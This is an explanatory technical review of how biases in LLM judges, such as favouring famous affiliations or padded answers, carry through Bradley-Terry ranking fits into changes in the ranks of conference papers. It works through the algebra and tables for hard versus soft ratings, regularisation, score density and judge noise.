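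Changing T does not affect the order either. Dividing every logit by 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1 and halves every score, so the ranking stays the same. Qian and colleagues credit this result to Fathullah and Gales's *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) and describe hard Bradley-Terry as the extreme case of a very small T.

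With consistent probabilities for every pair, A passes B whether the conversion uses the sign or the probability. With T = 1, the probability conversion puts A ahead of B by 0.02 logits, while the sign rule records only that A won.

The exact shape of the curve also seems to matter little. Fathullah and Gales tried five versions of the ranking model on comparisons that Flan-T5, a small language model, made between machine-written summaries. The average correlation with human rankings was 42.3% or 42.4% for all five. They also added the judge's ratings to the ranking model directly, as the mean and variance of each rating distribution, without converting them into wins or losses. This raised the correlation to 43.2%.

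### When the probabilities contradict each other

Probabilities are much less consistent when the judge compares two texts directly, because its answer for one pair need not agree with its answers for others. Its answer also depends on the order in which it sees the texts. A judge might prefer A with a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, but only 0.40 when B comes first. The usual remedy is to average the two probabilities, which gives 0.60 in this example. Qian and colleagues do this before every fit.

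Averaging does not remove contradictions between different pairs. Suppose that a judge gives these probabilities for three papers:

| Comparison | Judge's probability | Soft result | Hard result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.55 | 0.55–0.45 | 1–0 |
| A against C | 0.55 | 0.55–0.45 | 1–0 |
| B against C | 0.95 | 0.95–0.05 | 1–0 |

In the soft version, A has 1.10 wins and B has 1.40, so B ranks first even though the judge prefers A to B. In the hard version, A has two wins and ranks first. The hard version is better if the 0.95 is a quirk of the judge, because the exaggeration doesn't affect the ranking, but it loses useful information if B really is far better than C.

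Qian and colleagues tested both versions with eight small open models as judges on two collections of machine-written text, SummEval (news summaries) and Topical-Chat (conversation replies). The table shows the average correlation with human rankings for four of the judges and for all eight together. A correlation of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | SummEval, hard | SummEval, soft | Topical-Chat, hard | Topical-Chat, soft |
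|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.15 | 34.06 | 48.35 | 40.39 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 45.48 | 43.56 | 43.22 | 35.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.61 | 42.40 | 50.67 | 53.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.98 | 50.40 | 63.66 | 59.42 |
| All eight pooled | 47.34 | 49.40 | 57.26 | 58.50 |

The hard version did better for six of the eight judges on each collection, although some of the differences were tiny. On a third, much smaller test, which ranked search results for seven questions, it did better for only three judges. When the researchers pooled the judges, the soft version did better on all three tests, probably because the judges' exaggerations partly cancelled out.

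Qian and colleagues attribute the hard version's advantage to contradictions, which they measure by counting cycles among triples of texts. Judges with more cycles generally gained more from the hard version. Mistral 7B is an exception. It had many cycles when judging the coherence of summaries but did better with the soft version.

For one quality, how engaging a reply is, the average cycle rate on Topical-Chat was 44%, which is higher than is possible if every pair has one winner. Each conversation has six replies, which form 20 triples, and at most eight of these (40%) could then be cycles. The reported figure therefore probably includes pairs where the judge's preference changed with the order in which the replies were shown.

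Some contradictions come from converting probabilities into verdicts too early. In the standard procedure that *TrustJudge* tested, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. With Llama 3.1 70B, 15.2% of groups of five responses contained a contradiction. Most contradictions involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict reduced the figure to 4.4%.

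Stronger judges also contradict themselves less. When models compared responses directly and each order of presentation produced a separate verdict, Wang, Zhang and Choi found contradictions in 22% to 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's triples and 2% to 3% of GPT-4o's. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons with many cycles can distort the ranking.

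None of these experiments varied an author's affiliation, so they show which version agrees better with human rankings but not which is less affected by bias. The arithmetic suggests a trade-off. If an affiliation raises the judge's probability by 0.02, the soft version adds 0.02 wins. The hard version adds nothing if the probability goes from 0.70 to 0.72, but a whole win if it goes from 0.49 to 0.51.

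## What the Bradley-Terry fit does with a constant bias

Converting ratings to wins can make a small bias much larger, but the Bradley-Terry fit that follows usually does not amplify it further. If a bias adds the same number of logits to a paper in every comparison, the fit adds exactly that number to the paper's score. If every paper meets every other equally often, the fit ranks papers by total wins. Scores can change a lot when a paper wins nearly all its comparisons, but the ranking often stays the same. These results follow from algebra, so they hold for any judge that meets their assumptions.

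### A constant bias passes straight into the score

Suppose a judge favours papers from famous universities by c logits. Its choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with each paper's apparent quality, φᵢ, in place of its true score, θᵢ. The apparent quality is θᵢ + c for a paper from a famous university and θᵢ for any other paper.

The fit finds the scores at which each paper's actual wins equal its expected wins under the model. Over many comparisons, i's share of wins against j approaches the probability given by this formula. Setting every paper's score to its apparent quality φ therefore makes the expected wins match the actual ones. No other set of scores does this, apart from adding a constant to all of them, so the fit recovers φ. A paper from a famous university thus gains exactly c on the others. With soft Bradley-Terry, which uses the judge's probabilities directly, this is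 true even with one comparison per pair.

In the earlier example with three papers, A, B and C had scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Suppose these are their true qualities, and the judge now favours B by 0.1 logits. B's odds against each rival rise by a factor of exp(0.1), or 1.105. In 15 comparisons with each rival, B's expected wins rise from 5 to 5.34 against A and from 10 to 10.33 against C. Fitting the model to the new totals puts B 0.1 logits closer to A and 0.1 further ahead of C. Software that centres the scores on zero will show B rising by only 0.07 and the other two falling by 0.03. With thousands of papers, the effect of centring is negligible.

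A real bias may not be constant. For example, a famous name might sway a judge only when two papers are close. If the bias is small and the pool is large, the fitting condition shifts the paper's score by a weighted average of its biases against different rivals. Each comparison has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the paper's chance of winning it. The weight is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 when the paper leads by 3 logits. Suppose half of a paper's rivals are its equals and half are 3 logits weaker. A bias of 0.2 logits raises the score by 0.17 if it applies only against the equals and by 0.03 if it applies only against the weaker papers, both less than the bias itself.

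### More comparisons do not repair the ranking

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* and draw out what it means for rankings. They argue that a larger lead always gives a higher chance of winning, so a complete set of win rates fits only one set of gaps between papers. A model that matches a biased judge's win rates must therefore reproduce the gaps in apparent quality, so a better paper falls behind a favoured one whenever its true lead is smaller than the bias. Their proposition assumes that the favoured feature is unrelated to quality, but the scores equal quality plus bias even without that assumption. This matters for affiliation, because famous universities may well submit better papers on average.

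More comparisons make this error more certain. Suppose a paper from a little-known university is better than a paper from a famous one by 0.05 logits, and the judge's bias favors the famous university by 0.1 logits. An unbiased judge would prefer the better paper 51.2% of the time, but this judge prefers it 48.8% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the better paper still has about a 40% chance of coming out ahead by luck. After 10,000, that chance is below 1%.

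Xu, Zeng and colleagues also observed this with real judges, though they studied a bias towards wordy answers. They wrote sets of 30 short answers about the Moon, each assembled from true and false statements, so they knew how accurate every answer was. Five answers in each set contained only true statements. They padded about half of the answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, and had language models compare every pair in both orders. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking put only half of the five best answers in its top five after 120 comparisons, and still only half after all 870. With GPT-5.1 and several other strong judges, which padding affected less, the same method ranked all five in the top five.

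Other kinds of error persist in the same way. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of judges that differed in consistency, then fitted a model that treats them all alike. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. An affiliation bias would have the same effect on the confidence intervals in a ranking of papers, because they describe how much the scores would vary if the same judge, with the same bias, made a new set of comparisons.

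### With an equal schedule, the ranking is the order of total wins

If the judge compares every pair of papers n times, the fitting condition becomes

wins of i = n × sum of P(i beats j) over all other papers j

Ranking papers by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. Suppose paper i has a higher fitted score than paper k. Then i has a better chance than k of beating any third paper, and a more than 50% chance of beating k. Every term in the sum for i is therefore larger than the matching term for k, so i has more wins. By the same argument, two papers with equal scores have equal wins.

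Butler and Whelan describe this as a familiar property of balanced schedules in sport. It also explains why soft Bradley-Terry could rank B above A in the previous section. The judge preferred A, but B had more wins in total. When papers are compared with different papers, or with different numbers of them, win totals no longer determine the order.

This matters most for the sign rule, which gives a full win to the paper with the higher soft rating. Paper A had a soft rating of 6.40, or 6.45 with a famous university, and paper B had 6.43. Suppose they compete with three other papers, P, Q and R, and the judge's ratings decide each pair once:

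| Paper | Soft rating | Wins if A has no university | Wins if A has the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.90 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 6.47 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6.43 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 6.40 or 6.45 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 6.10 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by wins gives the same order as sorting by soft rating, so the Bradley-Terry model adds no rank reversals. The university gives A one extra win, but A still passes only B, as it would in a sort by soft rating.

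The same is true of hard ratings. If ties count as half wins, all papers rated 7 get the same score, and all papers rated 6 share a lower one. In the earlier example with 1,000 papers, a shift of 0.02 points gave one paper about 477 extra wins because it pushed the hard rating from 6 to 7. Rounding caused that jump, and a plain sort by hard rating would have shown it too.

When ratings are drawn at random and papers have an equal schedule, a paper's win total depends on how its possible ratings compare with those of the whole pool, so the fit instead sorts papers by their average percentile. Suppose 48% of all drawn ratings are 6, another 48% are 7, and 2% each are 5 and 8. If bias toward a famous university moves 0.05 of a paper's probability from 6 to 7, the paper's average percentile rises by 2.4 points. Moving the same probability from 7 to 8 raises it by only 1.25 points, although the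 soft rating rises by 0.05 in both cases. The first shift has the larger effect because 6s are far more common than 8s. This difference also arises in the win totals, before the fit.

### Why perfectly consistent verdicts have no finite scores

Verdicts from the sign rule never contradict each other, so no finite Bradley-Terry scores fit them. In the table, P wins all four of its comparisons, so the fitting condition requires its four win probabilities to add up to 4. But with finite scores, every Bradley-Terry probability is below 1. The same problem then arises for Q, which beats every other paper except P, and so on down the list.

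Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this record is 0.04 for a lead of 1 logit, 0.62 for 3, 0.94 for 5, and 0.9995 for 10. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead maximizes the likelihood.

Butler and Whelan call this situation complete separation, and they note that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because the estimates don't exist. If the program prints its latest scores anyway, the gaps between them depend partly on when it stopped. Comparing such scores with and without an author's university could therefore show a large change unrelated to the size of the bias.

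The penalty on large scores that solves this problem is called regularisation. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) includes a version of this, maximum a posteriori estimation, alongside a faster way to compute ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues subtract (λ/2) × θᵢ² from the logarithm of the likelihood for every paper, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an equal schedule, the fitting condition becomes

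wins of i = n × sum of P(i beats j) + λθᵢ

The proof about total wins still works. If i has a higher score than k, both parts of the right-hand side are larger for i, so i must have more wins. The penalty makes the scores finite without changing the order.

The size of the gaps, however, now depends on the penalty. Suppose three papers have a perfectly consistent order and the judge compares each pair once:

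| Strength of the penalty, λ | Top paper | Middle paper | Bottom paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 |

Every row has the same verdicts. If a famous university affiliation moves the middle paper to the top, the paper's score rises by 0.59 logits under the strongest penalty and by 3.39 under the weakest, but it gains one place in both cases. The soft rating behind those verdicts could have risen by 0.01 points or by a whole point. Score gaps are therefore a poor measure of bias when verdicts come from the sign rule, even though the ranking is sound.

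### Why scores change so much near certainty

The lead in logits rises with the win rate p at a slope of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. The same change in win rate therefore shifts the lead far more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

| Win rate against one rival | Extra wins per 1,000 comparisons | Change in lead, logits | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 10 | 0.04 | 7 |
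| 95% to 96% | 10 | 0.23 | 41 |
| 99% to 99.5% | 5 | 0.70 | 121 |

A bias that is constant in logits shifts the score by the same amount at every win rate. Near certainty, the score rises more steeply with win rate, but the bias raises the win rate by less, and the two effects cancel. For example, a bias of 0.1 logits raises a win rate of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and one of 99% by only about 0.1, and the fit converts both increases back into 0.1 logits. The score changes more near certainty only if the bias adds a fixed number of percentage points to the win rate, or if a few extra wins come from chance.

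Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how the slope affects predictions for pairs that no one has compared. Suppose a judge has compared papers i and j only with a third paper, k. The Bradley-Terry model can still predict how i would do against j. If i's win rate against k changes slightly, the prediction changes by

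pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) / (pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ))

times as much, where pᵢⱼ is the predicted chance that i beats j, and pᵢₖ is the chance that i beats k. The bottom of this fraction approaches zero as i's win rate against k approaches 100%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the ratio has no upper limit, and that the same is true of any model in which the chance of winning rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the lead.

In their example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, so i and j are both far stronger than k. A small change in i's win rate against k then changes i's predicted win rate against j by about 22 times as much. If i beats k 98.01% of the time, the model predicts that i beats j half the time. Raising i's win rate against k by about two percentage points, to 99.99%, raises the prediction to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, apparently an arithmetic slip).

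Sensitivity this extreme occurs only with certain combinations of the two known win rates. If both rates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the ratio would exceed 2 in 7% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Real preferences can be more lopsided. The researchers examined two reward models, which score AI replies, on 8,552 pairs of replies. One model gave the reply people preferred at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of pairs, and the other did so in 2%. How often a judge is this certain about two conference papers would depend on the judge and on how similar the papers are.

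They also tested whether language models show the same sensitivity after training. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. No dataset compared the first animal with the third, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. When the first beat the second 99% of the time, small changes in the data could swing the model's preference between the first and third from near 0% to near 100%. A second model, Zephyr 7B, behaved similarly. When the first beat the second only half the time, the preference between the first and third changed more gradually. Some of the large swings happened where the theory does not predict them, which the researchers suggest may be due to the models' existing preferences and difficulties in training. The experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact formula, and a language model trained on preferences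 is not a Bradley-Terry fit.

One of their examples with a reward model illustrates this sensitivity. They added one sentence to a good reply, which lowered its chance of beating a bad reply from 99.9% to 98.2%. Against a different bad reply, its chance fell from 95.3% to 43.8%. The drops are 1.7 and 51.5 percentage points, but both are about 3.3 in logits, because the added sentence changed the reply's score by the same amount in each case. Even a large score bias is hard to see in the win rate when a reply is almost certain to win, and it becomes obvious only against a closer rival.

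A large score change need not affect the ranking either. Suppose the judge compares four papers only with the same reference paper, so that each paper's lead over the reference follows directly from its win rate:

| Paper | Win rate without bias | Win rate with bias | Elo lead without bias | Elo lead with bias | Rank without bias | Rank with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 99% | 99.5% | 798 | 920 | 1 | 1 |
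| X | 95% | 95% | 512 | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 50.5% | 50.5% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 50% | 51% | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The bias adds 121 points to W's score and 7 to Z's, but only Z gains a place. W was already first, and Z needed just 4 points to pass Y. How far a bias moves a paper in the ranking depends on how close the other papers' scores are, and a paper that wins 99% of its comparisons usually has few others near it.

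### Judge noise and the ratio c/τ

How much quality a logit represents depends on the size of the judge's errors. Hamilton and colleagues describe a derivation of the Bradley-Terry model in which a judge perceives the strength of each item with some random error and picks the one that seems stronger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices fit the model exactly. Each score is then the item's true strength multiplied by a constant that grows as the errors shrink. Halving the judge's errors doubles every gap in score between the same papers.

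Comparisons alone cannot determine this constant. Xu, Tan and colleagues give each judge a discrimination parameter, which multiplies every gap between items, and prove that the data determine only the product of parameter and gap. Doubling all the gaps and halving every judge's parameter leaves each win probability the same. The data can still show which of several judges discriminate more sharply, but Qian and colleagues point out that when there is only one judge, the scores absorb the parameter.

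If a bias shifts the quality that the judge perceives, reducing the judge's noise enlarges both the bias and the quality gaps between papers, measured in logits, by the same factor. Suppose a paper from a little-known university leads one from a famous university by 0.3 logits, and a bias of 0.1 favors the famous university. The better paper wins 55.0% of comparisons instead of the 57.4% it would win without the bias. If the judge had half the noise but the same bias in perceived quality, the lead would be 0.6 and the bias 0.2, and the better paper would win 59.9% of comparisons instead of 64.6%. The bias has grown from 17 to 35 Elo points and lowers the paper's win rate by nearly twice as many percentage points, but it is still a third of the lead, so the better paper stays ahead. Better judges may also be less biased, in which case the bias would shrink relative to the lead.

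To find out how many papers change places, the score bias has to be compared with the quality spread, τ. A better paper falls behind a favoured one when

θᵢ − θⱼ < c

Dividing both sides by τ gives

(θᵢ − θⱼ)/τ < c/τ

The left side is now the paper's lead in standard deviations, which does not depend on the judge's noise. So for a given distribution of quality and a given set of favoured papers, the share of pairs that reverse depends only on c/τ.

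The probability rule from the previous section shows this for soft ratings, because it divides both the rating bias and the spread of the ratings by the same T. With a rating bias of 0.04 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 points across papers, the results are:

| T | Score bias, c | In Elo points | Quality spread, τ | c/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 69 | 5 | 8% |
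| 0.01 | 4 | 695 | 50 | 8% |

The same bias can appear as 7 or 695 Elo points, but the ranking is identical in every row. Two biases of equal size can also distort the ranking by very different amounts. A bias of 0.1 logits is 8% of the spread if τ is 1.25, but 40% if τ is only 0.25 because the papers are very similar or the judge is very noisy.

Two of the judges in the Moon experiment may illustrate this. Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated nearly the same bias towards padded answers for GPT-4o mini (0.98 logits) and DeepSeek-chat (1.00), but the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking found 56% of the best answers with GPT-4o mini and 80% with DeepSeek-chat. DeepSeek-chat may have separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones more widely, which would make the same bias a smaller share of the spread. With only five sets of answers for each judge, chance could also explain part of the difference.

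## From a score shift to places gained or lost

A bias that adds c logits to a paper's score moves the paper up one place for each rival that scored less than c logits above it. Unless the text says otherwise, the figures calculated from this assume that scores follow a normal distribution and contain no random error.

Let f(x) be the density of scores at x, meaning the share of papers per logit. The gap then holds a share of about f(x) × c, so with N papers

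places gained ≈ N × f(x) × c

A normal distribution with standard deviation τ is densest at its mean, where f is 0.399/τ. With 7,158 papers, as in the ranking by Zhang and colleagues, a bias of 0.1τ lifts an average paper by about 7,158 × 0.399 × 0.1 = 286 places. The same bias is worth much less to a paper that is already near the top:

| Paper's score before the bias | Places gained | Percentile points gained |
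|---|---|---|
| Average | 286 | 4.0 |
| 1τ above average | 173 | 2.4 |
| 2τ above average | 39 | 0.5 |
| 3τ above average | 3 | 0.04 |

Above the average, the rule slightly overstates the gain, because the favoured paper passes fewer others with each further increase in score. The exact figure for the second row is 165.

Scores in real rankings cluster more unevenly than a normal curve. Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, calls groups of items with similar scores "dense regions". In an example with computer science departments, changing four publications in total drops the top university to third place, but dropping it to fourth requires changing 17.

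### Places and percentiles

A gain of 286 places is the same movement as a gain of 4 percentile points, though it sounds much larger. The same percentile gain is worth more places at a larger conference. At a workshop with 70 papers, a bias of 0.1τ would lift an average paper by about three places. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that ICLR 2027 had 40,458 submissions with public ratings. Among that many, the same bias would lift an average paper by about 1,600 places.

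The change in percentile is a better guide to acceptance than the number of places gained, because a conference usually accepts a roughly fixed share of its submissions. A gain of 4 percentile points gets a paper accepted only if it was less than 4 points below the cutoff. Most of the 286 places don't affect anyone's decision unless the conference publishes the full ranking.

### When other papers get the same shift

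The rule so far applies when only one paper benefits. If half of all papers carry a famous affiliation, and these papers are spread evenly over the range of quality, a favoured paper passes only papers without one. A favoured paper of average quality then gains 143 places instead of 286, and an average paper from the other half loses 143. If every paper received the same bonus, the ranking would not change.

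A large shift in ratings can therefore leave the ranking about as good or bad as before. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions under ten different prompts. With a basic prompt, its ratings were 1.46 points above the human average. A longer prompt, which included telling it to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut the excess to 0.20 points. The rank correlation with human ratings hardly changed, going from 0.377 to 0.387. (Two rankings can agree equally well with human reviewers without agreeing with each other, so some papers may still have moved a long way.)

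Another prompt included an instruction to lower the model's first rating by about one point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. This brought the average rating within 0.05 points of the human average, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321. Other instructions in the prompt also changed, so the uneven deduction may not be the only cause of the drop in correlation.

### Why bunched ratings make a small bias matter more

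The density at the centre of a normal distribution is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the number of places that a small score shift moves a paper near the middle of the ranking. If AI judges rate papers within a narrower band than people do, a bias of a few hundredths of a point moves a paper further in an AI ranking than in a human one.

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) compared three models with human reviewers on 200 ICLR papers and 200 papers from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The table gives the standard deviations they measured. The gains are calculated for an average paper with a rating bias of 0.05 points, treating the ratings as continuous.

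| Reviewer | ICLR, standard deviation | Gain, percentile points | NeurIPS, standard deviation | Gain, percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.87 | 2.3 | 1.17 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.11 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 2.0 |

Bonifazi and colleagues conclude that human ratings are more dispersed than the models' ratings. This is true for all three models at ICLR, but at NeurIPS the ratings from both Gemini models vary more than the human averages. Averaging several reviewers' ratings reduces their spread, so individual human ratings would vary more than these averages do.

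A narrow band of scores does not by itself make a bias important. If a judge compressed its whole scale into half the range, its affiliation bias would presumably shrink by half too, and c/τ would stay the same. The bias has more effect on rank only if the judge distinguishes poorly between good and bad papers but still responds to the university.

Several studies suggest that AI judges give papers of different quality nearly the same score. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that GPT-4o rated papers almost exclusively between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while the two AI judges, reading the text without figures, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. One of the AI judges favoured prestigious authors by 0.06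 points, which may be noise. That is under 2% of the 3.4-point gap between clear rejections and clear accepts in the human scores, but about 30% of the gap in the AI judges' text-only scores, which was at most 0.2 points.

Newer models do better, except near the top. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none separated the few papers selected for talks from those accepted as posters. The median human rating was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks, while the median rating from GPT-5.4 and Claude was 6 for both groups and Gemini's was 8 for both.

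These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models. Human ratings helped determine which papers became talks, and the other study used human ratings to define its clear rejections and clear accepts, so a judge with different but reasonable tastes would also seem poor at telling strong papers from weak ones.

Human ratings are bunching as well. Arbuzov and colleagues found that by 2025, six in ten first-round ICLR ratings were a 5 or a 6, the values on either side of the acceptance threshold. They estimate that the variance between papers fell from 0.73 in 2023 to 0.49 in 2025. This makes the standard deviation 18% smaller, so a given shift in score moves an average paper about 22% further in the ranking.

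With coarse ratings, the smooth density rule can fail completely. ICLR 2027 used four rating levels and had about three reviews per paper. In a simulation of that conference by Arbuzov and colleagues, 21% of papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance line. A bias too small to change any rating could still break ties among these papers. It would lift a paper from the middle of the tied group to the top, past about 4,200 papers, or about a tenth of the conference.

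Among the AI judges, GPT-4o mini has the most complete measurements for affiliation bias, though they come from separate studies. Audits by Vasu and by Howell found a bias of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 points, or 5% to 11% of the standard deviation of its ICLR ratings (0.83). A bias of that size would raise an average paper by 1.9 to 4.3 percentile points, or about 140 to 310 places among 7,158 papers. The true ratio of bias to standard deviation could be higher, because the 0.83 includes random variation as well as differences in quality.

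### A measured case: one penalty, read two ways

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the density rule, but with a different bias. The study took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the section where authors state how they used AI. One version stated that no AI was used. Another stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, and that the authors had reviewed each step.

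One of the six judges, Jev, is a model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing a review. These probabilities provide both a hard rating, which is the most probable level, and a soft rating, which reflects all the probabilities. The agent statement lowered the soft rating of 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. The hard rating fell by only 0.11 points on average, because the most probable level often stayed the same while probability moved to lower levels.

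Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers on Jev's rating alone. They switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement and calculated the share that would be rejected. To allow for Jev's inconsistency, they subtracted the share that would have been rejected after a second review of the unchanged paper.

| | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|
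| Distinct values | at most 6 | 111 |
| Average drop, points | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Extra rejections among accepted papers, percentage points | 13 | 77 |

In one run, 33 of the 41 accepted papers lost their place on soft ratings, and 6 did on hard ratings. If each paper had lost the average of 0.44 points, those 33 papers, or 22% of all submissions, must have scored less than half a point above the acceptance line. At that density, even a bias of 0.05 points would move a paper by about 2.5 percentile points.

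It is hard to predict how many papers a drop in ratings will push out without knowing the density of ratings near the acceptance cutoff. Gemini 4 Argon, asked for a rating alone, lowered its ratings by 0.48 points and rejected 16 percentage points more of its accepted papers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its ratings by only 0.19 points and rejected 18 points more. Both rejection figures are very uncertain, but Gemini's penalty was two and a half times as large as Claude's and clearly did not cause two and a half times as many rejections.

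The estimates of affiliation bias from hard ratings rely on the assumption that hard and soft ratings shift by similar amounts on average. Jev's results also weaken this assumption, because Jev's hard ratings shifted only a quarter as much as the soft ratings. If the judges in the ICLR audit behave the same way, their soft ratings could be more biased than the rough estimates suggest.

### How many pairs change order

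The density rule describes one paper. To measure the damage to a whole ranking, take a random paper from the favoured group and a random paper from the other group. Suppose that both groups have the same distribution of quality. The difference between the two true scores is then normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ√2. The bias reverses the pair if the less favoured paper is better by less than c, which happens with probability

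Φ(c/(τ√2)) − 1/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At c = 0.2τ, this is Φ(0.141) − 0.5, or 5.6%.

If each group has half of the 7,158 papers, there are 12.8 million cross-group pairs, and the bias reverses about 720,000 of them. Favoured papers gain about 200 places on average, and the others lose about 200. How large this shift looks again depends on the unit, since 200 places are 2.8 percentile points.

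If the papers famous universities submit are in fact better by half a standard deviation on average, the share of reversed pairs falls only from 5.6% to 5.2%.

### The top of the ranking

Near the top, a bias moves an individual paper up only a few places, but it changes the make-up of the top few percent more than that of the top half. With two groups of equal size and quality and a bias of 0.2τ, the favoured group gets 54% of the places in the top half, 60% in the top 5% and 63% in the top 1%. Among 7,158 papers, the favoured group gets about 215 of the 358 places in the top 5% instead of 179, so about 36 places go to different papers.

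These two results are compatible because few papers are near a high cutoff, but they make up a large fraction of those above it. Raising a group's scores by 0.1τ increases the number of its papers above the median by about 8%, in the top 5% by about 22%, and in the top 1% by about 30%.

| c/τ | Gain for one average paper, percentile points | Cross-group pairs reversed | Favoured group's share of the top 5% |
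|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.4% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 5.6% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 19.1 | 13.8% | 74% |

The second column is for a single favoured paper, and the last two are for a bias that half of all papers receive.

The rise in the favoured group's share towards the top depends on the normal curve, whose tail thins out ever faster. If the number of excellent papers fell more slowly, by the same proportion for each extra logit, the share would stop rising. No one seems to have checked which shape fits the papers at a conference. If AI judges cannot tell the best accepted papers from the rest, as the results for posters and talks suggest, a bias could matter more at the top than the table indicates.

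Small biases can also build up at the top through repeated rounds, but that is a separate process, because a conference ranking is a single round. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) repeated a well-known simulation in which slightly biased performance ratings leave few women at the top of a company. They found that the large gap took decades of promotion rounds to appear and required the same average difference in ratings throughout.

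### Bias and noise as comparisons accumulate

So far the scores have had no random error. In practice, each score comes from a limited number of comparisons, m. A comparison between evenly matched papers contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the precision of a score, so m of them contribute m/4, and the standard error is

1/√(m/4) = 2/√m

With 10 comparisons per paper, the standard error is 0.63 logits, and with 838, the average in the ranking by Zhang and colleagues, it is 0.07. Both figures are calculated as if the rivals' scores were known and all matches were even, so the real standard errors are somewhat larger.

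Suppose the bias is 0.1 logits and the quality spread, τ, is 0.5. Both values are assumptions. No study has measured an affiliation bias in logits, and the score biases that have been measured are for other features and much larger. In the Moon experiment, for example, Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated that authoritative-sounding elaboration raised an answer's score by 1.78 logits with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and by 1.32 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

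Random error spreads the fitted scores out. If σ is the standard error, their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²) instead of τ. This lowers their density, so the same 0.1-logit shift moves a paper past fewer rivals. The table shows how far this shift would move a paper that would otherwise rank in the middle, and how far a random error of σ would move it.

| Comparisons per paper | Standard error, logits | Movement from luck, percentile points | Gain from the bias, percentile points |
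|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 28.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 20.3 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| 838 | 0.07 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |

More comparisons therefore make the bias easier to distinguish from chance and raise its effect on rank from 4.9 to 7.9 percentile points. The ratio c/τ determines the maximum effect on rank. Here the ratio is 0.2, and 838 comparisons already bring the effect within a tenth of a point of that maximum.

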